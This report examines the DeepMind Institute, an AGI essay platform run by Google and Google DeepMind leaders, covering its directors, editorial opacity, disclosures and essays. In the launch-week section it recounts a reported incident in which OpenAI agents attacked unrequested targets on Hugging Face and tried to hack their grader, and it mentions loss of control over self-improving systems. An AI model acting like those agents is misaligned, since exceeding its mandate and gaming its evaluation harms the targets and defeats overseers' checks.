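# The DeepMind Institute: who runs it, how it publishes, and how it differs from Google DeepMind's safety teams

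## What the DeepMind Institute is and how it was launched

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) is an online platform for essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything a human mind can do. Researchers from Google and from Google DeepMind, the main AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched it on 16 September 2026. Its directors are Demis Hassabis, James Manyika and Shane Legg, who is also its managing editor. The founders write on its home page that its purpose is to publish and discuss "creative, deeply informed ideas about a world with AGI". They call the essays "conversation starters" and ask readers not to take them as Google's official view.

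### The laboratory, AGI and think tanks

The institute shares its name with the company DeepMind, which Hassabis pitched to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, as he recalled in a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026). Google bought the company in 2014. In a note published on 20 April 2023, Hassabis told staff that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research would become a single unit called Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). He named Manyika as a partner in the planning and Legg as one of five people who would choose the members of a new scientific board. The institute's three directors have therefore worked together on the laboratory's affairs since at least the merger.

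Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, systems that generate video, music and interactive worlds, and systems that control robots. It had about 6,000 staff in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind*. An essay on the institute's platform about how to regulate or slow AI may therefore come from someone whose employer builds AI.

Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that the directors define AGI in the launch essay, "Introducing the DeepMind Institute", as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Hassabis had used almost the same words in an interview published by CMSWire, adding "and I mean all". He was responding to the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the term is poorly defined and that the industry has more or less passed AGI already. Hassabis flatly disagreed and said that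 AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

The word "all" makes this definition demanding. A model could prove theorems that no mathematician can prove and still fall short of AGI if it failed at an ordinary mental task that most people can do. The definition covers only cognitive abilities, so a system would not need a body to meet it. Checking whether a system meets the definition would be difficult because testers would first need an agreed list of the brain's cognitive capabilities. Testers with different lists could disagree about whether the same model was AGI.

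The founders call the institute a "platform", while *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, called it a think tank inside the company. A think tank publishes research and argument to inform public decisions but has no power to make them. Its staff write papers, brief officials and talk to journalists, and they have influence only by persuading others to act. The article's description fits what the institute does, but the words "inside the company" are needed because many readers will expect a think tank to have some distance from the industries it writes about, and the label alone is no evidence that this one does.

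### Launch day

The institute opened on a Wednesday with five pieces, counting the directors' introduction.

| Piece | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the DeepMind Institute* | Shane Legg, James Manyika, Demis Hassabis | Why the institute exists |
| *The case for reasoning transparency* | Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan | Keeping the step-by-step text that models write while working readable, so that people can check it for deception |
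| *Economic policy for AGI* | Julian Jacobs, Alex Imas | Eleven policies for managing economic disruption |
| *Principles for a new utopianism* | Stephen Cave | Which changes a society should want from AGI |
| *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* | Demis Hassabis | Testing the most capable models |

Hassabis first published the last of these, the framework, on X before the institute existed. The post *demis hassabis on the new coming age* collects replies to it from July 2026, several of them hostile.

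Accounts of what the institute published that day also differ slightly. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), which drew on an announcement Axios had received, listed the opening subjects as economic policy, reasoning transparency, global access and human flourishing. The home page at launch had no essay on global access. *The case for global benefit from AI* appeared in the institute's menu later and may be the essay the announcement referred to. The home page is the better source for what the first batch contained.

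The directors' case for the institute starts with timing. They write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", and they call this "a critical moment" for making sure that AGI is safe and that its benefits far outweigh its risks. "Soon" is hard to check as a forecast, but it does show that the three directors regard AGI as something to prepare for now. Legg took the same position in an interview with the Financial Times, where he said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI.

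They then argue that society cannot reach a consensus about AGI without first having a broad debate. Curi reported that they expect contributors from Google, Google DeepMind and the wider research community to disagree, and to change their minds as new evidence emerges in a fast-moving field. They say the essays "will not always agree", which amounts to a promise not to set an editorial line, so readers cannot take a claim in one essay as the view of the institute as a whole.

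An early example, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), appeared within eight days. It suggested that AGI may arrive as societies of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. The launch essay, which Manyika also signed, describes AGI as a system with the capabilities of a brain. The two descriptions are compatible if a large enough society of agents counts as one system, but they would lead regulators to check different things. A regulator worried about a single powerful model would test it before release, while one worried about a society of agents would also have to monitor how thousands of them interact.

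It is harder to judge from the first five pieces how wide the debate will be. The directors write about ensuring that "we build AGI safely", which treats the decision to build AGI as already settled. Many people in the field dispute that. Connor Leahy, one of those who replied to Hassabis in July, wants a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The institute's stated purpose doesn't exclude an essay arguing for a prohibition, but none of the first five pieces is about that.

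The directors name three risks in the launch essay. They describe two, cyberattack and biological harm, as current concerns. A capable model could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, or help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Both risks require a person with bad intentions, or at least an AI system that someone has directed toward harm. The third risk is "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". A self-improving system does the research needed to build its own successor. If each generation arrives before people can examine the last, they may be unable to correct or stop what they have made. The directors place this danger in the future, unlike a rival who had written about it four days earlier.

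### Origin and aims

The disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page attributes the platform to researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, without naming them or explaining how they came to the idea. Constantin reported that, of the three directors, Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, Hassabis is the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. The institute thus came from inside the company and answers to people near the top, which bears on how independent it can be.

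The directors write of a debate among people who disagree. Curi reported a further aim, to make complex academic research accessible to the public, which is closer to teaching. The institute could do both, but readers need to approach the two kinds of essay differently. An outside economist can examine the reasoning behind an argument about economic policy, whereas a statement about how unreleased models behave may rest on evidence that only the laboratory holds, so readers must decide how far to trust the author.

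### The week of the launch

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this self-improvement, which the institute's directors would place in the future, was already starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

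His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. The damage was small. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

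Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could verify safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent that time on alignment (making models reliably do what their makers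 intend).

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). By Monday, the heads of several of the largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

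When Legg spoke to the Financial Times about the new institute, he said that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. He called Amodei's proposal "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", in the words that Constantin relayed. Legg was sympathetic but promised nothing, whereas Altman accepted the general aim and made one specific promise. These were one director's remarks to a newspaper, so they don't commit Google DeepMind or establish the institute's position on slowing down.

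Constantin describes Amodei's proposal, to which Legg was sympathetic, as a call to slow releases of frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. Amodei's own text goes further and is about how fast companies improve capabilities. A company could hold a model back from the public for months while using it internally to build the next one. That would slow releases but do little about the self-improvement that worried Amodei most.

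The institute's founders were already familiar with the idea of slowing down. According to the Ukrainian news report *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), Hassabis's framework allows for stricter measures if the situation becomes serious enough, possibly including a coordinated slowdown among leading developers. Hassabis had published the framework in the summer, so Legg's answer in September was roughly what one would expect from a colleague of his. The dates also make it unlikely that the institute was a response to Amodei, since four days is very little time to conceive a publication, get it approved and fill it.

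On the afternoon of the launch, Albergotti (2026) questioned the talk of pacing in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that a race to build the biggest models at a cost of billions may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company might welcome a slower race for reasons that have little to do with safety, and that suspicion would apply to Google as much as to Anthropic.

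Later developments give the proposal's critics some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps by Anthropic. As an experiment, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei called it a "first small step". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found two weeks almost too little to discuss. Häggström had already compared the original plan to driving more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon when the only safe course is to stop.

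## Finding out who runs the institute and who answers for it

Legg was both the institute's managing editor and Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist when he told the Financial Times that a slowdown was worth considering. Hassabis and Manyika also hold senior posts at Google or Alphabet, so finding out who answers for the institute has to start with what all three do for the company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind day to day, isn't one of the institute's directors.

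### Shane Legg

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher, according to the wiki article *Shane Legg*. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg is now chief AGI scientist, but it isn't clear from the title whether he has a budget or a research team. He also leads an internal council on AGI safety. He presumably ranks below Kavukcuoglu in the laboratory, though the company's announcement of Kavukcuoglu's promotion in August 2026 didn't mention Legg.

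He has been involved with the term AGI for most of his career. Around the turn of the century he worked at WebMind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When Goertzel later needed a title for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, but the field took it from Goertzel's circle.

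Legg then tried to say precisely what such a machine would have more of. He worked in Switzerland with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and finished a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. The blog post *Lessons from Shane Legg* quotes the definition they arrived at: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter also wrote it as a formula:

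$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count the most, but an agent has to do well in a great many of them to score highly. The formula is a definition of intelligence rather than a test a laboratory could run, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

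Unlike the formula, Legg's later work compares AI systems with people. *Levels of AGI*, which he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, rates a system "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" or "virtuoso" if it reaches the 90th or 99th percentile. The producers of the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) recommended the paper as further reading. The launch essay also measures AGI against humans, but it requires all of the brain's cognitive capabilities rather than better performance than half of skilled adults at most tasks. An author who uses the term "AGI" loosely will have an editor who has spent two decades working on what it should mean.

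Legg has worried about the risks for nearly as long. In a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was a small startup, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He held this view long before Google had Gemini to sell, so it would be hard to argue that he took it up to help Google's public relations. But he has spent those years helping to build the technology, and his record doesn't show what he would do with a good essay that embarrassed his employer.

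According to *Lessons from Shane Legg*, Legg predicted in 2001 that human-level AI would arrive by 2028, and he still defends the date. The introduction on the DeepMind Institute home page begins "As we near AGI". A scholar who thinks AGI is many decades away would disagree with both Legg, as editor, and the premise of the site. Whether he publishes one will be a fair test of how much disagreement he wants.

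### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff about the change that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu did not take over the title of chief executive.

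Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis kept control of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. At Google DeepMind he advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "across models and research", and he works with Pichai on what he called "strategic and global AGI matters". So when Hassabis writes an essay about how companies should test their models, he has great influence over Google's models but no longer manages the people building them.

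How much changed in August is debatable. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. That fits what Hassabis told staff, that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". Investors seem to have taken the news more seriously, since Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%, but the fall can't be attributed to the news about Hassabis alone. It was also reported that day that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several well-known researchers to start a company, and Nolan noted that the next flagship Gemini model was months late.

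The change helps explain how Hassabis has time for an institute. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally" and that the new role would let him focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. The institute opened six weeks later. Neither message mentions the institute, so they don't establish that Google created the post for it, but publishing essays for policymakers is the kind of work Pichai described.

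Anyone citing Hassabis should check his job title. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind still described itself on its website as a team "led by our CEO Demis Hassabis", more than three months after he had given up the post. The August messages are the better source. Reporters who covered the institute's launch correctly called him chair.

Hassabis is both a director and an author at the institute. Whether he reads other people's drafts or has a vote on them is not public.

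### James Manyika

Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Curi referred to him by his rank, senior vice president. His responsibilities include Google Research, which does scientific work outside Google DeepMind, and Google Labs, which tries out experimental products. He is the only one of the three directors whose main job is outside Google DeepMind. News reports that describe the institute as Google DeepMind's own project therefore leave out the wider company's role, and Curi's headline, which names both Google and DeepMind, is more accurate.

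Manyika's influence within the company already shows in what the institute publishes. He wrote the essay on societies of agents with Benjamin Bratton, a visiting researcher at Google, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who is chief technology officer for technology and society, an area that falls under Manyika. A director can properly write with a colleague, but Legg, as managing editor, then has to handle a piece by a fellow director who far outranks most contributors, and an outside author can reasonably ask whether the same standards apply.

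In an interview with Curi at the launch, Manyika argued for treating safety as an international matter because people everywhere will use the technology, and he could not see how each country could deal with it separately. Legg similarly said that a scientific breakthrough in China, Japan or the United States advances the same frontier. Neither was discussing how the institute would choose its essays, but their remarks suggest that it would welcome contributors from outside Britain and America.

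Before joining Google in 2022, Manyika chaired a similar organization, the McKinsey Global Institute. It is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and it also publishes reports on the economy under its parent company's name. Because readers might suspect that McKinsey's clients influence the research, McKinsey states that its partners pay for it and that no business or government commissions it. Readers may not be reassured, but they can hold McKinsey to that claim. The DeepMind Institute's home page has no such statement.

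### What a managing editor decides

Legg's second title is less informative than it looks because a managing editor's job varies between publications. At a newspaper, the managing editor usually runs the newsroom's daily work under an editor-in-chief, who makes the final decisions. At many academic journals, the managing editor does administrative work, such as sending manuscripts to reviewers and chasing late reports, while senior academics decide what to accept. At a small magazine, one person may commission and edit the articles and decide when to publish them.

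The institute has not named an editor-in-chief above Legg. Curi reported that Legg leads the institute "as Managing Editor alongside" Manyika and Hassabis, which suggests that he ranks first among the three in editorial matters. This is the strongest evidence available, but it doesn't confirm that he has any particular power. Constantin gave Legg's title without describing the job.

It is unclear who commissions the essays. Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic, was either invited to write for the first batch or offered an essay that someone accepted. Legg is the obvious candidate for making that decision, but Manyika or Hassabis could equally have made it. It is also unclear who reviews the drafts. Legg might read every draft himself, send it to specialists inside Google, or send it to outsiders.

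Acceptance matters more, and the hard case is an essay by Hassabis, because Legg works for the laboratory that Hassabis chairs and ran until August. As managing editor, Legg has real authority over his most powerful colleagues only if he can reject such an essay or demand changes to it. The framework essay doesn't show whether he can, because Hassabis had published it on X before the institute existed, which left little to edit.

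One small piece of evidence about timing is in the web page code for Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, which gives a publication time of 4 September, twelve days before the institute opened. Someone therefore had the essay, or at least a page for it, ready before the launch and chose when the public would see it. It is not known whether Legg, all three directors or Google's communications staff made that choice. Journalists would be safer attributing the essay's publication to the institute than to Legg.

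### What the institute discloses about itself

The table lists the questions an experienced reader of think tank reports usually asks about such a body, with the answers available from the institute's home page at launch, two of its essay pages and the press coverage.

| Question | What is disclosed | Where | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A "platform" started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, with links to Google's terms and privacy policy | DeepMind Institute home page | Whether a separate company or charity exists |
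| Funding | Nothing | Nowhere in these sources | Who pays, how much, and whether outside authors receive a fee |
| Staff | Three directors and the authors of the essays | Constantin; essay pages | Any editors, fact-checkers or designers |
| Board | The same three directors | Constantin | Any trustees or advisers who could overrule them |
| Editorial policy | Essays give their authors' views, and authors may disagree | Home page; Curi | How to submit, who reviews, who can reject |
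| Conflicts of interest | Authors' posts | Essay pages by Cave and by Bratton and colleagues | Rules on payments, shareholdings and Google's access to drafts |
| Corrections | The time of the last change, in the code of the page | The same two essay pages | What changed, and how to report an error |

The "About" link in the home page menu, where most organisations would put this information, opens the launch essay. Curi's report of that essay covers the institute's purpose and the expected disagreement among authors, but not money or rules.

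Of the items in the table, legal form does most to determine what outsiders can find out. An American charity has to file a yearly return that shows its income and what it pays its leaders. A British company or charity has to file accounts and name its directors or trustees in a public register. If the institute is a project within Google, as it appears to be, none of these requirements apply to it, and the cost of an essay site is far too small to show up in Alphabet's accounts, so outsiders would depend entirely on what the institute chose to say.

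Legg, Manyika and Hassabis appear to head the institute as a director heads a university research centre. Nothing suggests that they are its directors in the sense of British company directors, who have legal duties and can be disqualified for neglecting them. The scientific board that Google DeepMind announced in 2023, which Kavukcuoglu was to lead, is closer to a board in the usual sense. But its remit was the laboratory's research, and no source connects it to the institute.

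Google or Alphabet employs all three directors, the site uses an address belonging to DeepMind, and its videos come from an online storage folder named after Google DeepMind's website, so the company probably pays most of the institute's costs. People the institute doesn't name also illustrated the essays and made an animation for Cave's. Payments to outside authors would matter most to a reader. Cave's essay lists two academic posts at Cambridge, and its table of contents has headings for acknowledgements, references and footnotes but none for funding or competing interests. That doesn't mean Google paid Cave, and a reader who wants to know would have to ask him or the institute.

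Google employees' connection to the company is easier to see, because their job titles appear beside their names. But senior staff at technology companies usually hold shares in their employer too, and the institute's essay pages list where an author works without disclosing such holdings. A university economist who published on AI regulation would often have to declare a comparable holding.

Corrections are the most practical problem for anyone who cites the essays. The page by Bratton and colleagues has a modification time 13 minutes after its publication time. Cave's has a modification time on launch day, which may only reflect someone making the page public. These times are in the page's code, where few readers will look, and they don't show what changed. If an author quietly softened a claim in December, someone who had quoted the September version could look careless or dishonest. Until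 the institute publishes a corrections policy, it is sensible to save a dated copy of any essay before citing it.

Going by the disclaimer on the home page, an essay's author answers for its ideas. Legg, as managing editor, is the natural person to approach about how the institute handled the essay. Google probably carries the legal responsibility as publisher, since the site links to Google's terms and no other organisation appears on it. The disclaimer keeps the essays from being Google's official view, but it doesn't change who publishes them.

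### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced a similar body, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026. Its head is Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, who took the new title of head of public benefit. Both institutes sit inside companies that build frontier models, have senior insiders as leaders, and address the effects of powerful AI on society.

The Anthropic Institute is a research organisation that Anthropic built from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tries to find out the worst that the company's models could do, for instance in hacking. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use the models, and the Economic Research team tracks effects on jobs and the wider economy. All three produce their own data. The DeepMind Institute has announced no research teams. Its authors do their research elsewhere, in Google's laboratories or at a university such as Cambridge,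 and publish their results or arguments on the institute's platform.

| | DeepMind Institute | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Legg as managing editor, with Hassabis and Manyika | Jack Clark |
| Research teams of its own | None announced | Three, moved from elsewhere in the company |
| Main product | Essays by named authors | Research by its staff |
| Parent | Google and Google DeepMind | Anthropic |

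This affects where a complaint should go. If an outside economist thinks a figure from Anthropic's Economic Research team is wrong, Clark can order the team to check it, because its members work for him. If the economist disputes a figure in a DeepMind Institute essay, Legg can ask the author to look again or attach a note, but he has no authority over the underlying research if the author is at Cambridge.

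In return, a platform can publish people who disagree with the company without employing them, and it can do so quickly because an outside author needs only an invitation. If Clark hired a critic, Anthropic would be paying that critic, whereas Legg can publish one who stays at a university and isn't paid by Google. Cave's appearance in the first batch shows that Legg or his fellow directors are willing to publish outsiders, though an essay on the principles of utopia was unlikely to cause Google much trouble.

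## Finding out how an essay was produced and whose views it gives

The institute hasn't explained how it chooses or checks its essays, so an essay's page is usually the best evidence of where the essay came from. Some of that evidence is in the text, and some is in the page's code, which any web browser can display. For example, the page for Cave's essay lists his posts at Cambridge, which makes him the only author in the first batch who clearly works outside Google.

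### What an essay page contains

Each page shows its authors' names, photographs and positions. Cave is listed as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Bratton is listed as a visiting researcher with Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team. That is accurate, but *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026) also lists him at the University of California, San Diego, and at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. A journalist relying on the essay page would call Bratton a Google researcher, though the paper might lead the same journalist to call him a professor who visits Google. The names on an essay page link to a section on contributing authors, which is worth checking before describing anyone as an insider or an outsider.

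Acknowledgements are more useful on a page like Cave's than in a journal article, because the institute describes no review process and authors often thank the people who commented on a draft. If an author thanks only colleagues at Google, the essay may have had no outside reader before publication. If an author thanks nobody, several outside readers may still have seen the draft.

The references show which claims a reader can check independently. They matter most in an essay about how a company's own models behave, where a citation to a published experiment lets other researchers check the method for mistakes. Footnotes are also worth reading, since authors tend to put qualifications there that press summaries leave out.

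The illustrations give some evidence of how the launch pieces were produced. Every piece has its own picture, and most of the file names number the pictures as parts of a series, so somebody prepared artwork for the batch as a whole. The file name of Cave's photograph ends in 260910, which looks like the date 10 September 2026. That is about halfway through the twelve days between the publication time in the page's code and the launch, so someone probably added the portrait to the page before it went public. This is closer to how a magazine works than to how a researcher usually posts to a personal blog. The dates don't show whether anyone checked Cave's argument during those twelve days.

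The code also contains short descriptions of each essay, which search engines and social media sites display beside a link. The page for the essay by Bratton and colleagues has two, and the one for search engines makes the firmer prediction. It says that the major transitions in life on Earth were highly social and that "the next intelligence explosion will be no different". (An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability as intelligent systems build better ones.) The one for social media says only that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents. It isn't known whether the authors or the institute's staff wrote these descriptions, so it is safer to quote the essay's main text.

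### The disclaimer

The disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute home page distinguishes the essays from Google's official view and describes them as "reflecting the author's ideas and research". This mainly affects who a proposal is attributed to. If Hassabis writes that companies should test their most capable models in a certain way, a journalist can report that Hassabis proposes it, but it would be wrong to report that Google has proposed it, and worse to report that Google has promised it.

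The disclaimer that an essay is not Google's official view does not show who at Google has seen it. The disclaimer would be accurate if nobody in management had read the essay, and also if several managers had read it, asked for changes and decided that it did no harm.

The disclaimer also applies to both a Cambridge academic and the chair of Google DeepMind, although readers will reasonably treat the two differently. The International Monetary Fund prints a similar warning on its staff's working papers, and economists accept it because the staff who write them usually rank far below the people who set the Fund's policy. If the Fund's managing director published a paper with the same warning, finance ministries would still study it for signs of what the Fund would do next. Hassabis's essay is closer to the managing director's paper. The disclaimer means the essay isn't a commitment, but it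 is still good evidence of what one of the most influential people at the company wants.

The disclaimer fits the launch essay least well, because in it the three directors explain why the institute exists, and nobody has more authority to do that. It makes sense to cite the essay as the institute's own account of its purpose, but not as a statement by Google.

The heading at the top of the same home page, "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field", credits the thinking to the laboratory, while the disclaimer at the bottom credits it to the individual author. Cave has no post at the laboratory, so the heading is wrong about his essay. The institute also gives search engines a slightly longer version of the heading, which adds "well-evidenced", so many people will see it without scrolling down to the disclaimer. This wording encourages mistaken headlines such as "DeepMind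 calls for a new utopianism".

The institute's terms "conversation starters" and "well-evidenced" don't fit together easily either. A conversation starter can be a half-formed idea that the author wants others to improve, so it would be unfair to attack it for lacking proof, while an essay advertised as well-evidenced deserves a stricter reading. Since the institute's description will fit some essays and not others, it is sensible to judge each one by what its author claims in it.

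The home page has no place for readers to reply, although the institute's stated purpose is to discuss ideas as well as publish them.

### Commissioning, review and submissions

According to the announcement Curi reported, the institute is meant as a forum for researchers at Google, at DeepMind and outside. But at launch its home page had no submission address, author guidelines or call for proposals. Most likely, the directors or their staff invite authors they already know or know of. A scholar without an invitation would have to write to Legg or to someone the institute has published.

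The institute's essays show no sign of peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to independent specialists before accepting it. Journals commonly print the dates they received and accepted an article, but the institute's essay pages give neither date, even in their code. Some essays may have had careful readers before publication, and an author who works at Google may have had to get a paper through the company's own checks, but the institute does not confirm either.

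An outside author who is invited to write an essay should get answers to a few questions in writing. The most important is whether anyone at Google other than the editor will see the draft and can insist on changes. The author should also ask who writes the title and the short descriptions, since the two descriptions of the essay on societies of agents differ so much. Other useful questions are whether the author may publish the essay elsewhere and what happens if the institute later wants to change or remove it. These are ordinary questions, and most journals and many magazines answer them on a page for contributors.

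### The eight pieces

The institute had published eight pieces by late September 2026.

| Piece | Date on the site (2026) | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the DeepMind Institute* | 16 September | Shane Legg, James Manyika, Demis Hassabis |
| *The case for reasoning transparency* | 16 September | Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan |
| *Economic policy for AGI* | 16 September | Julian Jacobs, Alex Imas |
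| *Principles for a new utopianism* | 16 September | Stephen Cave |
| *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* | 16 September | Demis Hassabis |
| *The case for global benefit from AI* | Probably 16 to 24 September | Not confirmed |
| *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* | 24 September | Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, James Manyika |
| *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* | Probably 24 September or soon after | Not confirmed |

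The two approximate dates come from the order of the site's menu, which lists titles without dates or authors. The introduction stays at the top, and the essays below it seem to run from newest to oldest, ending with Hassabis's framework, the oldest text. *The case for global benefit from AI* is just below the essay of 24 September, and *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* is just above it. If the institute orders the menu differently, these dates are wrong.

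The institute published three new pieces in about two weeks after its launch. That is fast for essays of this kind, and a poor guide to its later output, because new publications usually open with a stock of finished work, and Cave's page shows that this one did. Keeping up that pace for a year would take about seventy-five more essays. The menu is the place to start for a complete list, and should include anything added since September.

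### Who wrote them

Six of the eight pieces have confirmed authors. The table sorts those authors by their connection to Google. "Affiliated" authors have a formal Google role, but their main post may be elsewhere.

| Piece | Google staff | Affiliated | Outside | Unclear | Director among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reasoning transparency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
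| Economic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| New utopianism | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Framework for frontier AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Symbiotic intelligence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| **Total** | **8** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3 of 6** |

Hassabis and Manyika each appear twice, so the twelve author credits belong to ten people. Six of the ten are Google staff, counting Shah and Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind.

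Jacobs and Imas are in the "unclear" column because the home page gives their names but not their employers. Imas is well known as an economist at the University of Chicago, but an academic can also hold a post at a company, as Bratton does. The posts listed on their essay's page should show which column they belong in.

Bratton could be counted as either a Google insider or an outsider. He is a visitor in the Paradigms of Intelligence team, which his co-author Agüera y Arcas founded, according to a biographical note to *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, an earlier magazine article by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika. The same note says that Agüera y Arcas's book was to be published by MIT Press and Antikythera, the Berggruen Institute programme to which Bratton belongs. None of this is improper, and people who share an interest often publish together, but it would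 be a stretch to count the essay as an outsider's contribution to a debate with Google.

Between one and four of the ten authors are outsiders, depending on whether Jacobs, Imas and Bratton count. If those three don't, only Cave fulfils the promise to include outside researchers. Four out of ten would be a respectable start for a company-run platform.

The directors wrote or co-wrote three of the six pieces with confirmed authors. Without the introduction, which could hardly have come from anyone else, their share falls to two of five. If they had no part in the two pieces with unconfirmed authors, their share of the whole catalogue is three of eight. That is still high compared with most magazines, where the people in charge write an occasional column and leave most of the space to others.

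None of the ten people is writing for a ministry, regulator or other public body, though such bodies would have to carry out much of what an essay on economic policy or model testing recommends. Artists have contributed only as illustrators.

These numbers are small and come from the institute's first weeks, when it was natural to rely on in-house authors. Two outside authors in October would change the proportions noticeably, so the count is more useful as a baseline than as a way to judge the institute. A repeat count after a year would need the same columns and the same rule for visiting researchers to be comparable.

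### How an essay reaches the site

The essays had different histories before the institute published them, and those histories affect which date to cite and where to look for the evidence.

The directors obviously wrote the introduction for the site. Cave, Shah and Dragan also appear to have written their essays for it, because the home page marks only Hassabis's framework as having appeared elsewhere. This is weak evidence, since the institute might label a straight reprint but not an essay that reuses parts of an earlier paper.

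Hassabis's framework is a reprint of an essay he published on X while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. Someone who cites only the September version could wrongly assume he wrote it after stepping back from daily management. The home page mentions the original publication on X but not its date, so a careful citation needs both dates.

Jacobs and Imas condensed their essay from a working paper, which is a paper circulated before journal review. A policy adviser can use the essay to see which of the eleven policies they favour. An economist who wants to dispute their ranking will need the working paper, because authors usually cut assumptions and methods first when shortening a paper. If the two versions disagree, the working paper is probably the better guide to what Jacobs and Imas did, though the essay probably better shows what they wanted the public to take from it.

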